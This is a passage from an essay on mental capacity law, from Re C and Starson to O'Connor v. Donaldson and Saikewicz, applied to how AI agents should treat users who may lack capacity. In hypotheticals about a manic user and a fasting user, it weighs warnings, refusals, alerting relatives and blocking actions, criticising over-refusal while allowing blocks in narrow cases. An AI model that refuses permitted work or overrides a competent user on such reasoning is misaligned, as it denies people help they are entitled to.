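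*Patient can refuse treatment* (The Independent, 1993) reported that Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He found that nobody had rebutted the presumption in C's favour, and barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without C's written consent. The belief stage was in doubt because the outside psychiatrist had said that C did not really believe what the doctors told him, but the psychiatrist could not tell whether the reason was illness or ordinary conviction. Thorpe concluded that C believed it "in his own way". Parliament later left belief out of the Act's list, which seems sensible because many healthy people doubt their doctors.

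The Massachusetts Appeals Court had faced a similar refusal fifteen years earlier, in *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978). Candura, a 77-year-old widow, had already lost a toe and then part of a foot to gangrene. She agreed to have her leg amputated, withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation, agreed again some weeks later, and then refused again. She said that she had been unhappy since her husband's death, did not want to burden her children or live in a nursing home, and did not expect the operation to cure her. Her daughter asked to become her guardian in order to consent to the operation, and a probate judge agreed.

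Two psychiatrists gave evidence. Dr Kelley thought Mrs Candura incompetent, partly because she would not discuss the operation with him, which he took to mean that she could not face it. Dr Zeckel, who had got her to explain her reasons, thought her competent. The appeal judges unanimously sided with Mrs Candura. They accepted that her mind wandered and that her sense of time was distorted, but found no evidence that this stopped her from understanding that she was choosing death over life. They also noted that nobody had questioned her competence until she withdrew her consent. The hospital was still ready to operate if she agreed, so it doubted her competence only if she refused.

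*Starson v. Swayze* (2003) divided its judges more deeply. Scott Starson had no formal training in physics, but he had published papers in the field, and physicists called him Professor out of respect. He had a long history of psychiatric admissions, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and was in hospital after a court found him not criminally responsible for making death threats. He refused medication because earlier drugs had dulled his thinking and stopped his work. He said their normalising effect "would be worse than death for me". His doctors found him incapable of making the decision, and Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board agreed.

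The Supreme Court of Canada, by six votes to three, upheld the lower courts' decision to set aside the Board's finding that Starson lacked capacity. Under Ontario law, a patient has capacity if he is able to understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. The majority held that Starson did not have to call his condition an illness, so long as he could recognise that it affected him, and he had told the Board that he had shown symptoms of mania. The Board had concluded that he did not appreciate that he might get worse without treatment, but nobody at the hearing had asked him about it. The majority thought the Board had let its view of what was good for him influence its finding on capacity.

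The dissenting judges, led by Chief Justice McLachlin, thought the Board had ample evidence that Starson did not see his difficulties as a problem that medication might address, and that his delusions prevented him from understanding information about the treatment. They added that the court had only to decide whether the Board's conclusion was reasonable, even if other conclusions were possible. Starson's psychiatrist later came to fear that Starson would die and assessed him again, and in 2005 the Board confirmed a new finding of incapacity. His mother had regarded the Supreme Court's judgment as a life sentence. Starson's later decline shows how much a presumption of capacity can harm the person it protects, though it does not prove that he lacked capacity at the first hearing.

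In all three cases, someone who wanted to save the patient treated disagreement as a symptom. The legal test still leaves some room for this. In *Re T* (1992), which Thorpe followed in *Re C*, the Court of Appeal said that a patient needs more capacity for a more important refusal. It declined to give effect to a young woman's written refusal of a blood transfusion, which she had signed under her mother's influence and perhaps without knowing that she might die without one. *The Right to Choose* suggests that the court preferred paternalism in a borderline case. A graver decision usually involves more to understand, but this rule, like Feinberg's demand for more assurance as the stakes rise, can turn an assessor's dislike of a choice into a finding of incapacity.

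*Compassion, control, and decisions about competency*, an abstract in the American Journal of Psychiatry, proposes a much stronger safeguard. It concerns an elderly woman whom assessors found incompetent to refuse an amputation. The proposal would allow such a finding only if the patient also could not take in information about emotionally neutral matters or make ordinary decisions unrelated to the crisis. This test would have protected Mrs Candura. It would also let the refusal stand when a patient's only delusion is that her dead foot is healthy, and courts have generally been unwilling to go that far.

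### Children who can decide some things

Childhood is the status that survived, but the House of Lords weakened it in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, objected to government guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. She lost by three votes to two. Lord Fraser thought it close to absurd to say that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind on the matter.

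Scarman recognised that a fixed age is attractive because it gives certainty. But children mature gradually, and he thought that if the law needed rigid lines, Parliament should draw them after considering all the relevant facts. In 2002 the British government told Parliament that it read *Gillick* as a general principle about consent to treatment, beyond contraception (Hansard, 2002). But English courts held in the early 1990s that a judge may override even a competent minor's refusal of treatment.

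### How well people and machines judge capacity

Mrs Candura's psychiatrists agreed on nearly all the facts but reached different conclusions. When asked why, Zeckel said that he gave people the benefit of the doubt and that Kelley was more protective. Kelley called the difference philosophical. If that is typical, a finding of incapacity may depend on which doctor examines the patient.

Research suggests that judgments of capacity can vary between assessors, at least when doctors work without a structure. Daniel Marson and colleagues (1997) showed five physicians videotaped interviews with healthy older people and with patients who had mild Alzheimer's disease. The physicians agreed about the healthy group 98% of the time, but about the patients only 56% of the time, which was little better than chance. Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) found much higher agreement in a study of 55 psychiatric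 inpatients. Two interviewers saw each patient separately, up to a week apart, using a structured interview that Grisso and Appelbaum had helped to design. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The contrast is encouraging for the functional test, but the studies covered different patients, and assessors who agree can still be wrong.

Evidence about language models comes mostly from tasks related to assessing incapacity. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts in deciding how much support people with neurodevelopmental disorders should receive. The models rated their own intellectual humility higher than the experts rated theirs, with an average score of 41 against 29, but humility was unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.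 There is therefore little reason to trust a model's judgment of a user's state of mind just because it says it might be mistaken. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a systematic review, describes the models as aids that summarise information and help plan treatment, while clinicians make the important judgments.

In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues ran eight models through sixteen scripted conversations in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. They did worse when the user hinted at the delusion instead of stating it, which is the more realistic case because people losing touch with reality rarely say so. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

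Even reliable detection of psychosis or mania would settle only part of the legal question. C had an undisputed psychosis and could still decide about his foot. Relying on detection alone would return the law to a status test, which judges capacity by diagnosis. Clinicians also disagree about how an AI should respond. When OpenAI asked mental health professionals in 2025 to grade its models' replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

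### Age prediction as a return to status

Chatbot companies have nevertheless adopted one status test, age, on a large scale. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model considers how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can overrule the date of birth a user entered. It can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it.

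An account that the system classes as under 18 moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The account stays open and the user can still ask questions. These examples do not include factual advice on contraception, so the system need not conflict with *Gillick*. But it gives a thoughtful 17-year-old and a naive 13-year-old the same protections, which is the rigidity Lord Scarman wanted to avoid.

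An adult the system misclassifies as a minor gets an email and a prompt to verify his age. He does this through a separate company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only age information, and OpenAI then stops predicting his age. This is a fairly good appeal process because the user learns of the decision, can challenge it at any time and keeps most of the service in the meantime.

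OpenAI concedes that the prediction "is not perfect", but its help page gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reported that adults had been placed in the teen version. Many of them objected less to the extra step than to giving up more personal data to correct someone else's mistake. Selfie checks also make errors. When the US standards agency NIST tested facial age estimation in 2024, the best software was wrong by about three years on average, which matters much more for a 19-year-old than for a 50-year-old. OpenAI should publish how often it misclassifies adults and how many of them give up before verifying.

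Some legislators would require proof of age instead of relying on predictions. In October 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make companies verify the age of every chatbot user and keep minors away from AI companions. Supporters argue that children can lie about their birthdays and that guessing age from behaviour will miss some of them. Opponents reply that the checks make every adult hand over sensitive data to protect a minority of users. They can cite the messaging service Discord, which disclosed the same month that intruders might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age.

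Predicting age and offering an optional check seems the better arrangement for general-purpose chatbots, as long as the restrictions stay as narrow as OpenAI's. A status rule is tolerable here partly because a document can prove a user's age. If a company used the same method to put users into a "possible mental illness" mode, a misclassified adult would have no comparable proof. He could only argue that he was well, and the system might count his insistence against him, as Dr Kelley counted Mrs Candura's silence against her.

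### A user who seems manic

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has used the same AI agent for a year, mostly for work emails. One morning at four, she sends it forty messages in an hour. She writes that she has not slept since Sunday and has never felt better. She wants the agent to send her resignation and spend her £30,000 savings on stock for an online shop she thought of that evening.

The agent can see what time she is writing, how quickly she sends messages, what she says about sleep and how far all this departs from her usual manner. With a year of her writing to compare, it may notice a change that a doctor meeting her for the first time would miss. But it cannot hear her voice, examine her or ask her sister what she is normally like. It also cannot easily rule out other explanations, such as jet lag after a flight from Singapore or finally losing patience with a job she has hated for years.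 Under the Act's principles, this pattern justifies looking more closely at her capacity but does not establish whether she has it.

The agent should therefore ask about each decision separately, because the user might be able to make one and not the other. Does she know how much notice she must give, and whether her employer would take her back? What would she live on in three months if nothing sold? Can she return the stock? What would she lose by waiting until Friday? A careful human assistant would ask these questions of anyone about to spend all their savings overnight, so they do not single her out as ill. The agent should also say why it is asking. Hiding a memory test in the conversation would be deceptive, and demanding a diagnosis or a list of her medicines would collect very private information that the agent could hardly interpret.

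She might reply that she has two months' rent in another account, can go back to agency work, and would rather fail at this than stay where she is. That answer would show that she understands the consequences and has weighed them. Her decision may be poor, but the agent can't justify obstructing it on the ground that she lacks capacity.

She might instead write that the shop cannot fail because the numbers in its name guarantee its success, and be unable to describe any future in which the money is gone. This is evidence that she cannot weigh the risk, an ability that mania often damages while leaving memory and understanding intact. The agent should try once more in different words, since the Act requires an assessor to help someone decide before finding that they cannot. Healthy founders also say foolish things about their companies, so the agent should check whether she can consider failure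 at all, however unlikely she thinks it is.

If she tells the agent to stop asking and get on with it, the agent learns very little about her capacity. Dr Kelley mistakenly treated unwillingness to discuss a decision as inability to make it. The agent may say that it is worried and that her capacity seems in doubt, but it has not established that she lacks capacity, and it cannot establish the impairment that section 2 also requires. Even a sound finding would cover only these two decisions on this night. She could still ask the agent to book a dentist appointment, and if she asked again about the shop after two nights' sleep, the agent would have to start again from the presumption that she can decide.

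## Danger and the least restrictive response

Even if the agent could establish that the woman writing at four in the morning was unable to weigh the risk to her savings, it would still have to decide what to do. If the supplier accepts returns, the agent might not need to do anything. If not, it might only need to ask her to wait until Friday. Judges faced a similar decision once they had found someone mentally ill, and for a long time many accepted a need for treatment as reason enough to confine that person. American courts later required a danger that confinement would prevent, and some also asked whether a less restrictive measure would prevent it.

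### From need for treatment to danger

Josiah Oakes's family put him in a Massachusetts asylum. They thought he was insane, partly because he had become engaged to a young woman of bad reputation within days of his wife's death. In *In re Oakes* (1845), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw refused to release him. Shaw based the right to restrain insane people on a "great law of humanity" and wrote that it covered those whose liberty would endanger themselves or others, but only for as long as the restraint was necessary.

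Shaw also thought a judge should consider whether restraint would help the patient recover, which gave later officials a reason to confine people who threatened nobody. Some laws required even less justification. *Involuntary Civil Commitment* (Rogers, 2023) describes how Elizabeth Packard entered an Illinois state hospital in 1860 under a law that let a husband commit his wife without evidence that she was ill. After her release she campaigned for judicial safeguards and won changes in four states.

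By 1971 Wisconsin required mental illness for commitment, but a judge could commit any mentally ill person he considered a proper subject for custody and treatment. That October, police took Alberta Lessard to a Milwaukee mental health centre, and she challenged the law. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court ruled in her favour. It noted that commitment could take away a patient's right to vote, drive or make contracts, and reasoned that someone facing such losses needs protections like those of a criminal defendant. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) summarises the ruling as requiring the state to prove both illness and dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt and to make sure that no less restrictive alternative was available. The evidence of danger also had to include a recent act, attempt or threat. The Supreme Court later settled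 on a lower standard of proof.

### Donaldson's fifteen years

Kenneth Donaldson's father thought his son had delusions. In January 1957 a Florida county judge committed Donaldson to the state hospital at Chattahoochee with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, and he stayed there for almost fifteen years. He had earned his own living for about fourteen years before he was committed. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), when he sued, nobody produced evidence that he had ever endangered himself or anyone else.

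The superintendent, Dr J. B. O'Connor, could release harmless patients but would not release Donaldson. When a halfway house offered to take Donaldson in 1963, O'Connor replied that he would release him only to his parents. This was apparently O'Connor's own rule. Donaldson was 55, and his parents were too frail to care for him. A college friend made the same offer four times between 1964 and 1968, and O'Connor refused each time. For long periods Donaldson lived in a room with sixty patients. The hospital called this "milieu therapy", which its staff conceded in court was a euphemism for confinement. Soon after O'Connor retired, the staff helped Donaldson obtain his release, and he found a responsible job in hotel administration.

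A jury awarded Donaldson $38,500. The Supreme Court sent the damages back for reconsideration because O'Connor might have had immunity, but it agreed unanimously that O'Connor had violated Donaldson's right to liberty. It held that a state may not confine "without more" a nondangerous person who can survive safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing and responsible family or friends.

The words "without more" limit the ruling considerably. The jury had found that Donaldson received no treatment, so the Court did not decide whether a state may confine a harmless person to treat him. It also left open whether dangerous patients have a right to treatment. *The Pendulum Swings* and Rogers both describe the case as a general bar on committing people who are not dangerous, which is more than the Court said. Burnstein's *Constitutional Law*, a note written when the decision was new, more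 accurately limits the ruling to hospitals that provide only custodial care.

"Dangerous" also covered more than suicide or violence. In a footnote, the Court said a person is a danger to himself if he is "helpless to avoid the hazards of freedom", even with the aid of family or friends. But the state could not confine people merely to raise their standard of living, because a mentally ill person may still prefer "his home to the comforts of an institution".

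That last point matters for an AI agent that knows how a user sleeps, eats and spends. The agent can nearly always find some way the user would be better off living differently, but nothing in *Donaldson* supports acting against his wishes on that ground. The agent should also take account of the help he already has. If the man crossing the mountains has arranged to phone his sister every evening, he is in less danger than if he had told no one about his trip, and the agent has less reason to do anything more.

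### Grave disability and the recent expansion

A rule that covers only acts and threats can miss someone who is slowly starving. Many states therefore also allow commitment of people who are "gravely disabled", which California's 1967 law defined as being unable, because of a mental disorder, to provide for one's own food, clothing or shelter. Pennsylvania covers similar cases by counting an inability to meet one's need for nourishment or care as danger to self, according to *Involuntary Commitment Petitions in Allegheny County* (2015), a report by the Pittsburgh area's human services department.

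In 2023 California widened its definition to cover people who cannot secure their own safety or necessary medical care, including when the cause is a severe substance use disorder. The law let counties wait until January 2026 to apply the change, and many did. In 2025 New York amended its law to clarify that a substantial risk of harm can include being unable to meet basic needs for food, shelter or medical care. That July, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to seek the reversal of court decisions that obstruct the commitment of mentally ill people who are dangerous, or who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves.

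Supporters of these changes point to a real problem. *The Pendulum Swings* reports that states closed 84% of their hospital beds between 1970 and 2018, while community services never grew enough to replace them. Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll estimated that the closures accounted for 4% to 7% of the growth in imprisonment between 1980 and 2000. But when Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's amendments, she cited violent incidents on the subway. Protecting passengers falls under the police power, and it does not explain why the state should confine a man who cannot feed himself but has never threatened anyone.

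It is also doubtful that narrow criteria kept people from getting care. California's State Auditor examined the question in 2020 and found no evidence for expanding the criteria. Committed patients waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed. In New York, the waiting list for court-ordered outpatient treatment already exceeded 800 people when the new rules took effect. A state that makes more people eligible for confinement without adding places mostly makes the waiting list longer.

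### What the search for alternatives did for Mrs Lake

A policeman found Catherine Lake, aged sixty, wandering the streets of Washington, D.C., in September 1962. A jury found her of unsound mind, and a judge committed her to St Elizabeths, a mental hospital. A psychiatrist later testified that she was senile, was no danger to others and would not hurt herself on purpose. But she tended to wander. She once left the hospital for about 32 hours, was slightly injured, and thought she had been away only a few hours. Her husband and sister wanted her home but could not pay for the care she needed. The trial judge kept her in the hospital and said she could apply again for release if she could show that another facility was available.

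*Lake v. Cameron* (1966), decided five to four by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, held that Mrs Lake should not have to find alternatives to confinement herself. Congress had recently authorised judges to order other courses of treatment, and Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote that confining people for their own protection "should not go beyond what is necessary". Unlike the government, Mrs Lake had no way of finding out what the city offered, so the trial judge had to look into home nursing, day care, foster care and public money for private care. He also had to consider an identity card that would let the police take her home, and to make every effort to find something she would accept.

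Warren Burger, who later became Chief Justice and wrote separately in *Donaldson*, dissented. He pointed out that Mrs Lake had asked only for her release and that judges are not equipped to survey a city's social services. He thought it "unmitigated folly" to send a confused woman who had already been molested by strangers back onto the streets with an identity tag. He also doubted that she would be any freer in a locked rest home with a more pleasant name.

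The search for a less restrictive alternative found nothing suitable for Mrs Lake. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1967), Judge Leonard Walsh of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that she needed constant supervision, which ruled out the identity card, day care and part-time help. The hospital's foster homes would not take someone who wandered. D.C. Village, a public institution, could not stop residents from leaving, and public funds would not cover a private nursing home with enough supervision. Walsh wrote that the inquiry "has shown the need" but "has not shown the availability", and Mrs Lake stayed in a closed ward.

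Most American jurisdictions now require officials to consider alternatives before commitment, although the Supreme Court has never held that the Constitution requires this. The duty to consider alternatives, such as a nursing home, does not include funding for them. Bleicher, in *Compulsory Community Care for the Mentally Ill*, observed that even where the law covered many kinds and degrees of illness, cases usually ended in either hospitalization or release. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court used disability discrimination law to require states to offer community care to suitable patients who do not oppose it, but only where the state can reasonably accommodate them.

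The way Judge Walsh described Mrs Lake's need also helped decide the result. At an earlier hearing, a psychiatrist had testified that she needed "attention" rather than constant medical supervision, and that he would not object to a nursing home. Once the judge said she needed constant supervision, almost nothing except a closed ward could provide it. An AI company could make the same mistake by defining its aim as stopping the man from crossing the mountains, which only a refusal or a block can achieve. If the aim is for him to come home alive, a safer route or a daily check-in might be enough.

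When no milder option exists, a company also has a weaker excuse than the city had, because it designs the product and can add one. Adding a short delay, or a setting where users name someone to contact, costs far less than building a nursing home.

### Whether confinement helps

The case for confining someone for his own good assumes that confinement will help him. This is hard to test because doctors try to hospitalise the people who are most unwell, so hospitalised patients may do worse than others even if the hospital helps them.

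Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem by using differences between doctors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an emergency physician decides whether to hold someone for up to five days. The next free doctor generally takes the most urgent case, so which doctor a patient sees is close to random. Doctors' hospitalisation rates range from 64% of the people they evaluate at the 5th percentile to 93% at the 95th. The researchers compared patients who arrived at the same hospital in the same kind of shift but saw doctors who hospitalise more or less often. They used 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, made between June 2014 and the end of 2023.

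They estimated the effect of hospitalisation on patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release, roughly 43% of those evaluated. They estimated that hospitalisation nearly doubled this group's risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, from 1.1% to 2.1%, and its risk of facing a violent crime charge, from 3.3% to 5.9%.

Part of the explanation may be that a hospital stay disrupts the rest of a patient's life. Earnings fell by $1,128, or about 19%, in the following quarter. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. The researchers found no meaningful change in outpatient care or in whether patients took their medication.

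deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts that the assignment of doctors was random and that they affected patients only by hospitalising them. The first doubt seems the weaker one. Patients' recorded characteristics predicted whether they were hospitalised but not whether they saw a strict doctor. The second is harder to dismiss, because no test can rule it out. A different team treats patients once they are admitted, but a doctor who hospitalises fewer people might also be better at calming them or arranging help at home.

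Even if the estimates are right, they do not apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise, to repeat evaluations or to people who choose to go into hospital. They come from one county with a high rate of hospitalisation, and borderline patients elsewhere may be more seriously ill. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy warn in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* against concluding that involuntary hospitalisation generally does more harm than good. The county, which employs Welle, accepted that its system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend" (Allegheny County DHS, 2025).

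An AI company should take the result as a reason to doubt its own strong measures in borderline cases, which are probably the ones it will see most. An alert that sends police to a user's door could also make him lose a day's work or a friend. The company can test its milder measures more directly than a hospital can test hospitalisation. Hospitalising people at random would be unethical, but there is little wrong with randomly showing users one of two sensible warnings to see which works better.

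### A ranking of AI responses

The table ranks what an AI can do about a dangerous request, from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | What the AI does | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives relevant facts | A little reading time |
| Warning | Says that the plan looks dangerous, and why | Annoyance, and some trust if the warning is wrong |
| Question or delay | Asks something before continuing, or waits for a stated time | Time, and privacy if the question is personal |
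| Partial help | Does part of the task and says what it has left out | Some liberty, and the effort of finishing the task |
| Refusal | Openly declines the whole task | Liberty, especially if no other help is available |
| Alerting someone | Tells a relative, a professional or the emergency services | Privacy, permanently, and often the user's trust |
| Blocking an action | Stops something the user has chosen to do | Liberty directly, and trust in the AI as an agent |

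Some cases will break this order. Holding a bank transfer for an hour is a block, yet most people would prefer it to a message telling their employer that they seem manic. Blocking comes last because the AI puts its own decision into effect, whereas someone who receives an alert can still decide to do nothing. But the AI can't take back an alert the way it can lift a block. A personal question can also be worse than a refusal. A user may not mind if the agent refuses to book a trip but resent being asked about his psychiatric history.

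A milder response counts as an alternative only if it would work, so the AI need not try a warning it has good reason to think useless. Following *Lake*, the AI should look for alternatives itself, because the user may not know what else the AI can do.

### An adult planning a prolonged fast

Suppose a 40-year-old woman asks the AI agent that manages her calendar and grocery deliveries to plan a religious fast lasting several weeks. On these facts, the agent should tell her who should not fast, which symptoms need medical attention, and that starting to eat again can itself be dangerous. It can then help her plan the fast.

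If she mentions that she takes insulin, the agent should warn her that the fast could kill her and urge her to talk to her doctor first. If the agent has reason to doubt that the choice is hers, it can ask her a question. She might write that her retreat leader will be furious if anyone stops early, and the agent could then ask what she would do if nobody would find out. If she also wants to cancel a month of groceries that night, it could ask to wait until morning, when cancelling would still be easy.

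She might say instead that she is recovering from an eating disorder and wants daily weight targets. Because the targets could make her illness worse, the agent should leave them out and tell her that it has. It can still help with her prayer timetable and with finding a clinician. Refusing the whole plan would require a more serious danger. If she has fainted twice and her doctor has told her to stop, the agent can decline to schedule any more days of fasting while still answering her questions about safety. It does not have to prove that she lacks capacity, since she can still fast without a timetable.

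Before alerting her sister against her wishes, the agent would need evidence of both serious danger and incapacity. A competent adult may refuse food even if she will die. In 1995 the English High Court held that prison staff could lawfully respect a hunger strike by a prisoner of sound mind. Pennsylvania's commitment test similarly concerns people whose mental illness leaves them unable to meet their need for nourishment, and this woman may be unwilling rather than unable. Suppose she writes that she is alone and has fallen, and then cannot say where she is or follow a simple question. If she doesn't respond to a suggestion that she call for help, the agent has a strong reason to contact someone, starting with anyone she has named for this purpose. If her life seems in immediate danger, it should contact the emergency services, and less proof may be enough.

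A block also requires a particular action worth stopping. In her confused state, she might tell the agent to cancel a nurse's nine o'clock visit. The agent could leave the appointment in place, tell her so, and keep following her other instructions. It would have no reason to freeze her bank card, because that would not make her any safer.

### When mild measures add up

One objection to this ranking is that it understates the burden of the lower steps. Unlike any court order for Mrs Lake, a company's warning can affect a very large number of people. A ten-second warning is trivial to one user, but showing it in ten million conversations a day takes up nearly 28,000 hours of people's time.

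The total time a warning takes has to be weighed against its total benefit. Showing the same warning to 10,000 people takes about 28 hours altogether, which is worthwhile if it keeps even one of them out of intensive care. The objection is stronger when people stop reading the warnings. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. A company that warns about everything may waste everyone's time and make people more likely to ignore the few warnings that matter.

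The burden also falls unevenly. Most users would never see a warning about fasting, while a Muslim who asks for evening recipes throughout Ramadan might see thirty. Someone who mentions a past depression might get a gentle question whenever he sounds tired. He may then stop mentioning it, and the agent will know less about him if he is ever in real danger.

A company should therefore count these measures per person as well as per conversation. It can make the agent respond to facts about the user, such as insulin use, rather than to any mention of fasting. Once a user has answered a warning, the agent should not repeat it unless something changes. The company should also withdraw a warning if testing shows that it doesn't change users' behavior.

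## Whose values guide the decision

A finding of incapacity allows somebody else to decide for a person, but it doesn't settle whose values should guide the decision. Suppose the woman writing at four in the morning really cannot weigh the risk to her savings, and the supplier takes no returns, so her AI agent is justified in holding something back. The agent still has to decide whether to hold her resignation, the £30,000 order, or both. A prudent stranger would probably hold both. Someone who had read her emails for a year might know that she has been planning to leave the job since spring but has never risked more than a few hundred pounds on anything, and might hold only the order.

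### One patient and three standards

Courts have mostly decided based on either the person's overall best interests or substituted judgment, which means choosing as the person would have chosen. A United Nations committee has proposed replacing best interests with the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Under that standard, when nobody can find out what a person wants, the decision-maker follows the interpretation that best fits what the person has said and done.

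An 84-year-old retired nurse with advanced dementia develops pneumonia in her care home. Her doctor thinks a drip in hospital gives her the best chance of recovering. She eats well, sings most afternoons and seems to enjoy her life. A doctor applying best interests in the traditional medical way would send her to hospital. But she worked for thirty years on wards for the elderly, and often told her daughter that she would want nothing to prolong her life once she could not recognise her children. She can no longer recognise them, so substituted judgment points to keeping her comfortable without antibiotics. On her last trip to hospital, she screamed in the ambulance and pulled out the drip, yet she swallows tablets without complaint. Someone interpreting her will and preferences might conclude that she accepts treatment but wants to stay where she is, and give her antibiotic tablets at the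 home.

A good lawyer could argue for a different answer under any of these standards. For instance, her views as a nurse could count towards her best interests, or be the best guide to her will. In practice, the standards differ mainly in how much weight they give her prospects, what she valued when well, and how she behaves now.

### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Courts first used substituted judgment for decisions about money. In 1816 an English court allowed a gift from the estate of a man of unsound mind to someone he had no duty to support, on the ground that he would have wanted to make it. In 1969 a Kentucky court used similar reasoning to let surgeons take a kidney from a man with an intellectual disability to save his brother. The court presumed that he would agree because he depended on his brother, which may have been right but also suited everyone else involved.

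The standard became famous through *In Re Quinlan* (1976). Karen Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing one night in April 1975 and suffered severe brain damage. Her father wanted authority to have her respirator disconnected. Friends testified about remarks she had made, but the New Jersey Supreme Court found these "without sufficient probative weight" to show what she would have chosen. It still let her guardian and family act on their best judgment about what she would want, provided that her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed she had no reasonable chance of regaining awareness. The court thought most people would make the same choice for themselves. When doctors removed the respirator, she breathed unaided and lived until 1985.

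Because the court had so little evidence about Karen herself, it relied on what people in general want and on trust in a loving family. That was probably reasonable, but the decision was only loosely about her own values.

A year later, Massachusetts judges had an even harder case. Joseph Saikewicz was 67 when doctors diagnosed him with leukaemia, according to the law journal article *Is 'substituted judgment' a valid legal concept?* He had a profound intellectual disability, could not speak, and had spent most of his life in institutions. Chemotherapy offered a fairly small chance of a remission lasting some months. Most people with his illness accept it, but in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977) the court said this had no direct bearing on what he would choose. Other patients know why they are in pain and can hope, while he would know only that strangers were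 hurting him and perhaps tying him down. A fair comparison would be with people whose doctors had told them only to expect pain and possible restraint.

The court upheld the decision not to give Saikewicz chemotherapy. It said that a judge should make the choice the patient would make if competent, while taking into account his "present and future incompetency". The judge must therefore imagine a Saikewicz who could understand chemotherapy but also knew that he would not understand it. New York's highest court refused to do this in *In re Storar* (1981), which concerned a man who also had cancer and a similar disability. The court quoted an expert who compared the exercise to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

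New York had the stronger argument about method. Nearly everything persuasive in *Saikewicz* concerns how the treatment would feel to the patient, which is a question about his welfare. But the *Saikewicz* court usefully insisted that an incompetent person should have the same range of choices as everyone else, including the choice to decline treatment that most people accept. It also rejected any suggestion that his life was worth less because of his disability.

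An AI company can easily repeat the mistake in *Saikewicz*. After ten minutes of conversation with a user, an agent's estimate of what he would want on reflection is an estimate of what people like him want. Telling him that this is his own deeper wish would mislead him.

### The right to be wrong

Rubie Rogers and six other patients sued Boston State Hospital in April 1975 for medicating and secluding them against their will. The case went through three federal courts before nine questions from it reached the state's highest court. That court had already decided *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), about a man living outside hospital. *Roe* required a judge making a substituted judgment to give great weight to any preference the man expressed while presumably competent. The judge could depart from that preference only after finding that the man had lacked capacity when he expressed it,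 or that he would now change his mind on reflection because his circumstances had changed.

In *Rogers v. Commissioner of the Department of Mental Health* (1983), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts applied this approach to hospital patients. Being committed does not make a patient incompetent. If a judge separately finds that he is, the judge must then decide whether he would have agreed to antipsychotic drugs if competent. The judge considers factors including what the patient has said about treatment, how strong his convictions are, the effect on his family, the side effects, and his prognosis with and without the drugs. If he would have refused, the state may not medicate him, apart from narrow exceptions for emergencies.

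The court's most important departure from the best-interests standard was to say that a patient has a "right to be wrong" about treatment. Under substituted judgment, a judge must make the choice the patient would have made, even if the judge thinks it is a bad one. The profession's associations wanted a doctor to decide instead. The judges replied that working out what someone would want takes no medical expertise, and that hospital doctors had other interests, such as keeping order on an understaffed ward.

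While a federal order barred forced medication at the hospital outside emergencies, the great majority of patients kept taking their drugs, and most of those who stopped changed their minds within days. Doctors had reason to worry that patients would refuse drugs they needed, but a rule that lets people refuse may do less harm than it seems to, at least where staff try to persuade them. Massachusetts still uses these treatment orders. The Supreme Judicial Court's *Guardianship of M.Z.* concerns which court should issue one for a patient about to leave hospital, not whether judges should issue them.

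*Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) tested how much evidence of a patient's wishes a state may demand. Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in 1983 left her permanently unconscious, and her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. She had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes and found that this fell short. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling 5–4, noting that her remarks about not wanting to live as a "vegetable" did not deal with withdrawing food or water. The Court accepted that her parents would be well qualified to exercise substituted judgment if the Constitution required it, but held that a state may choose to defer only to the patient's own wishes.

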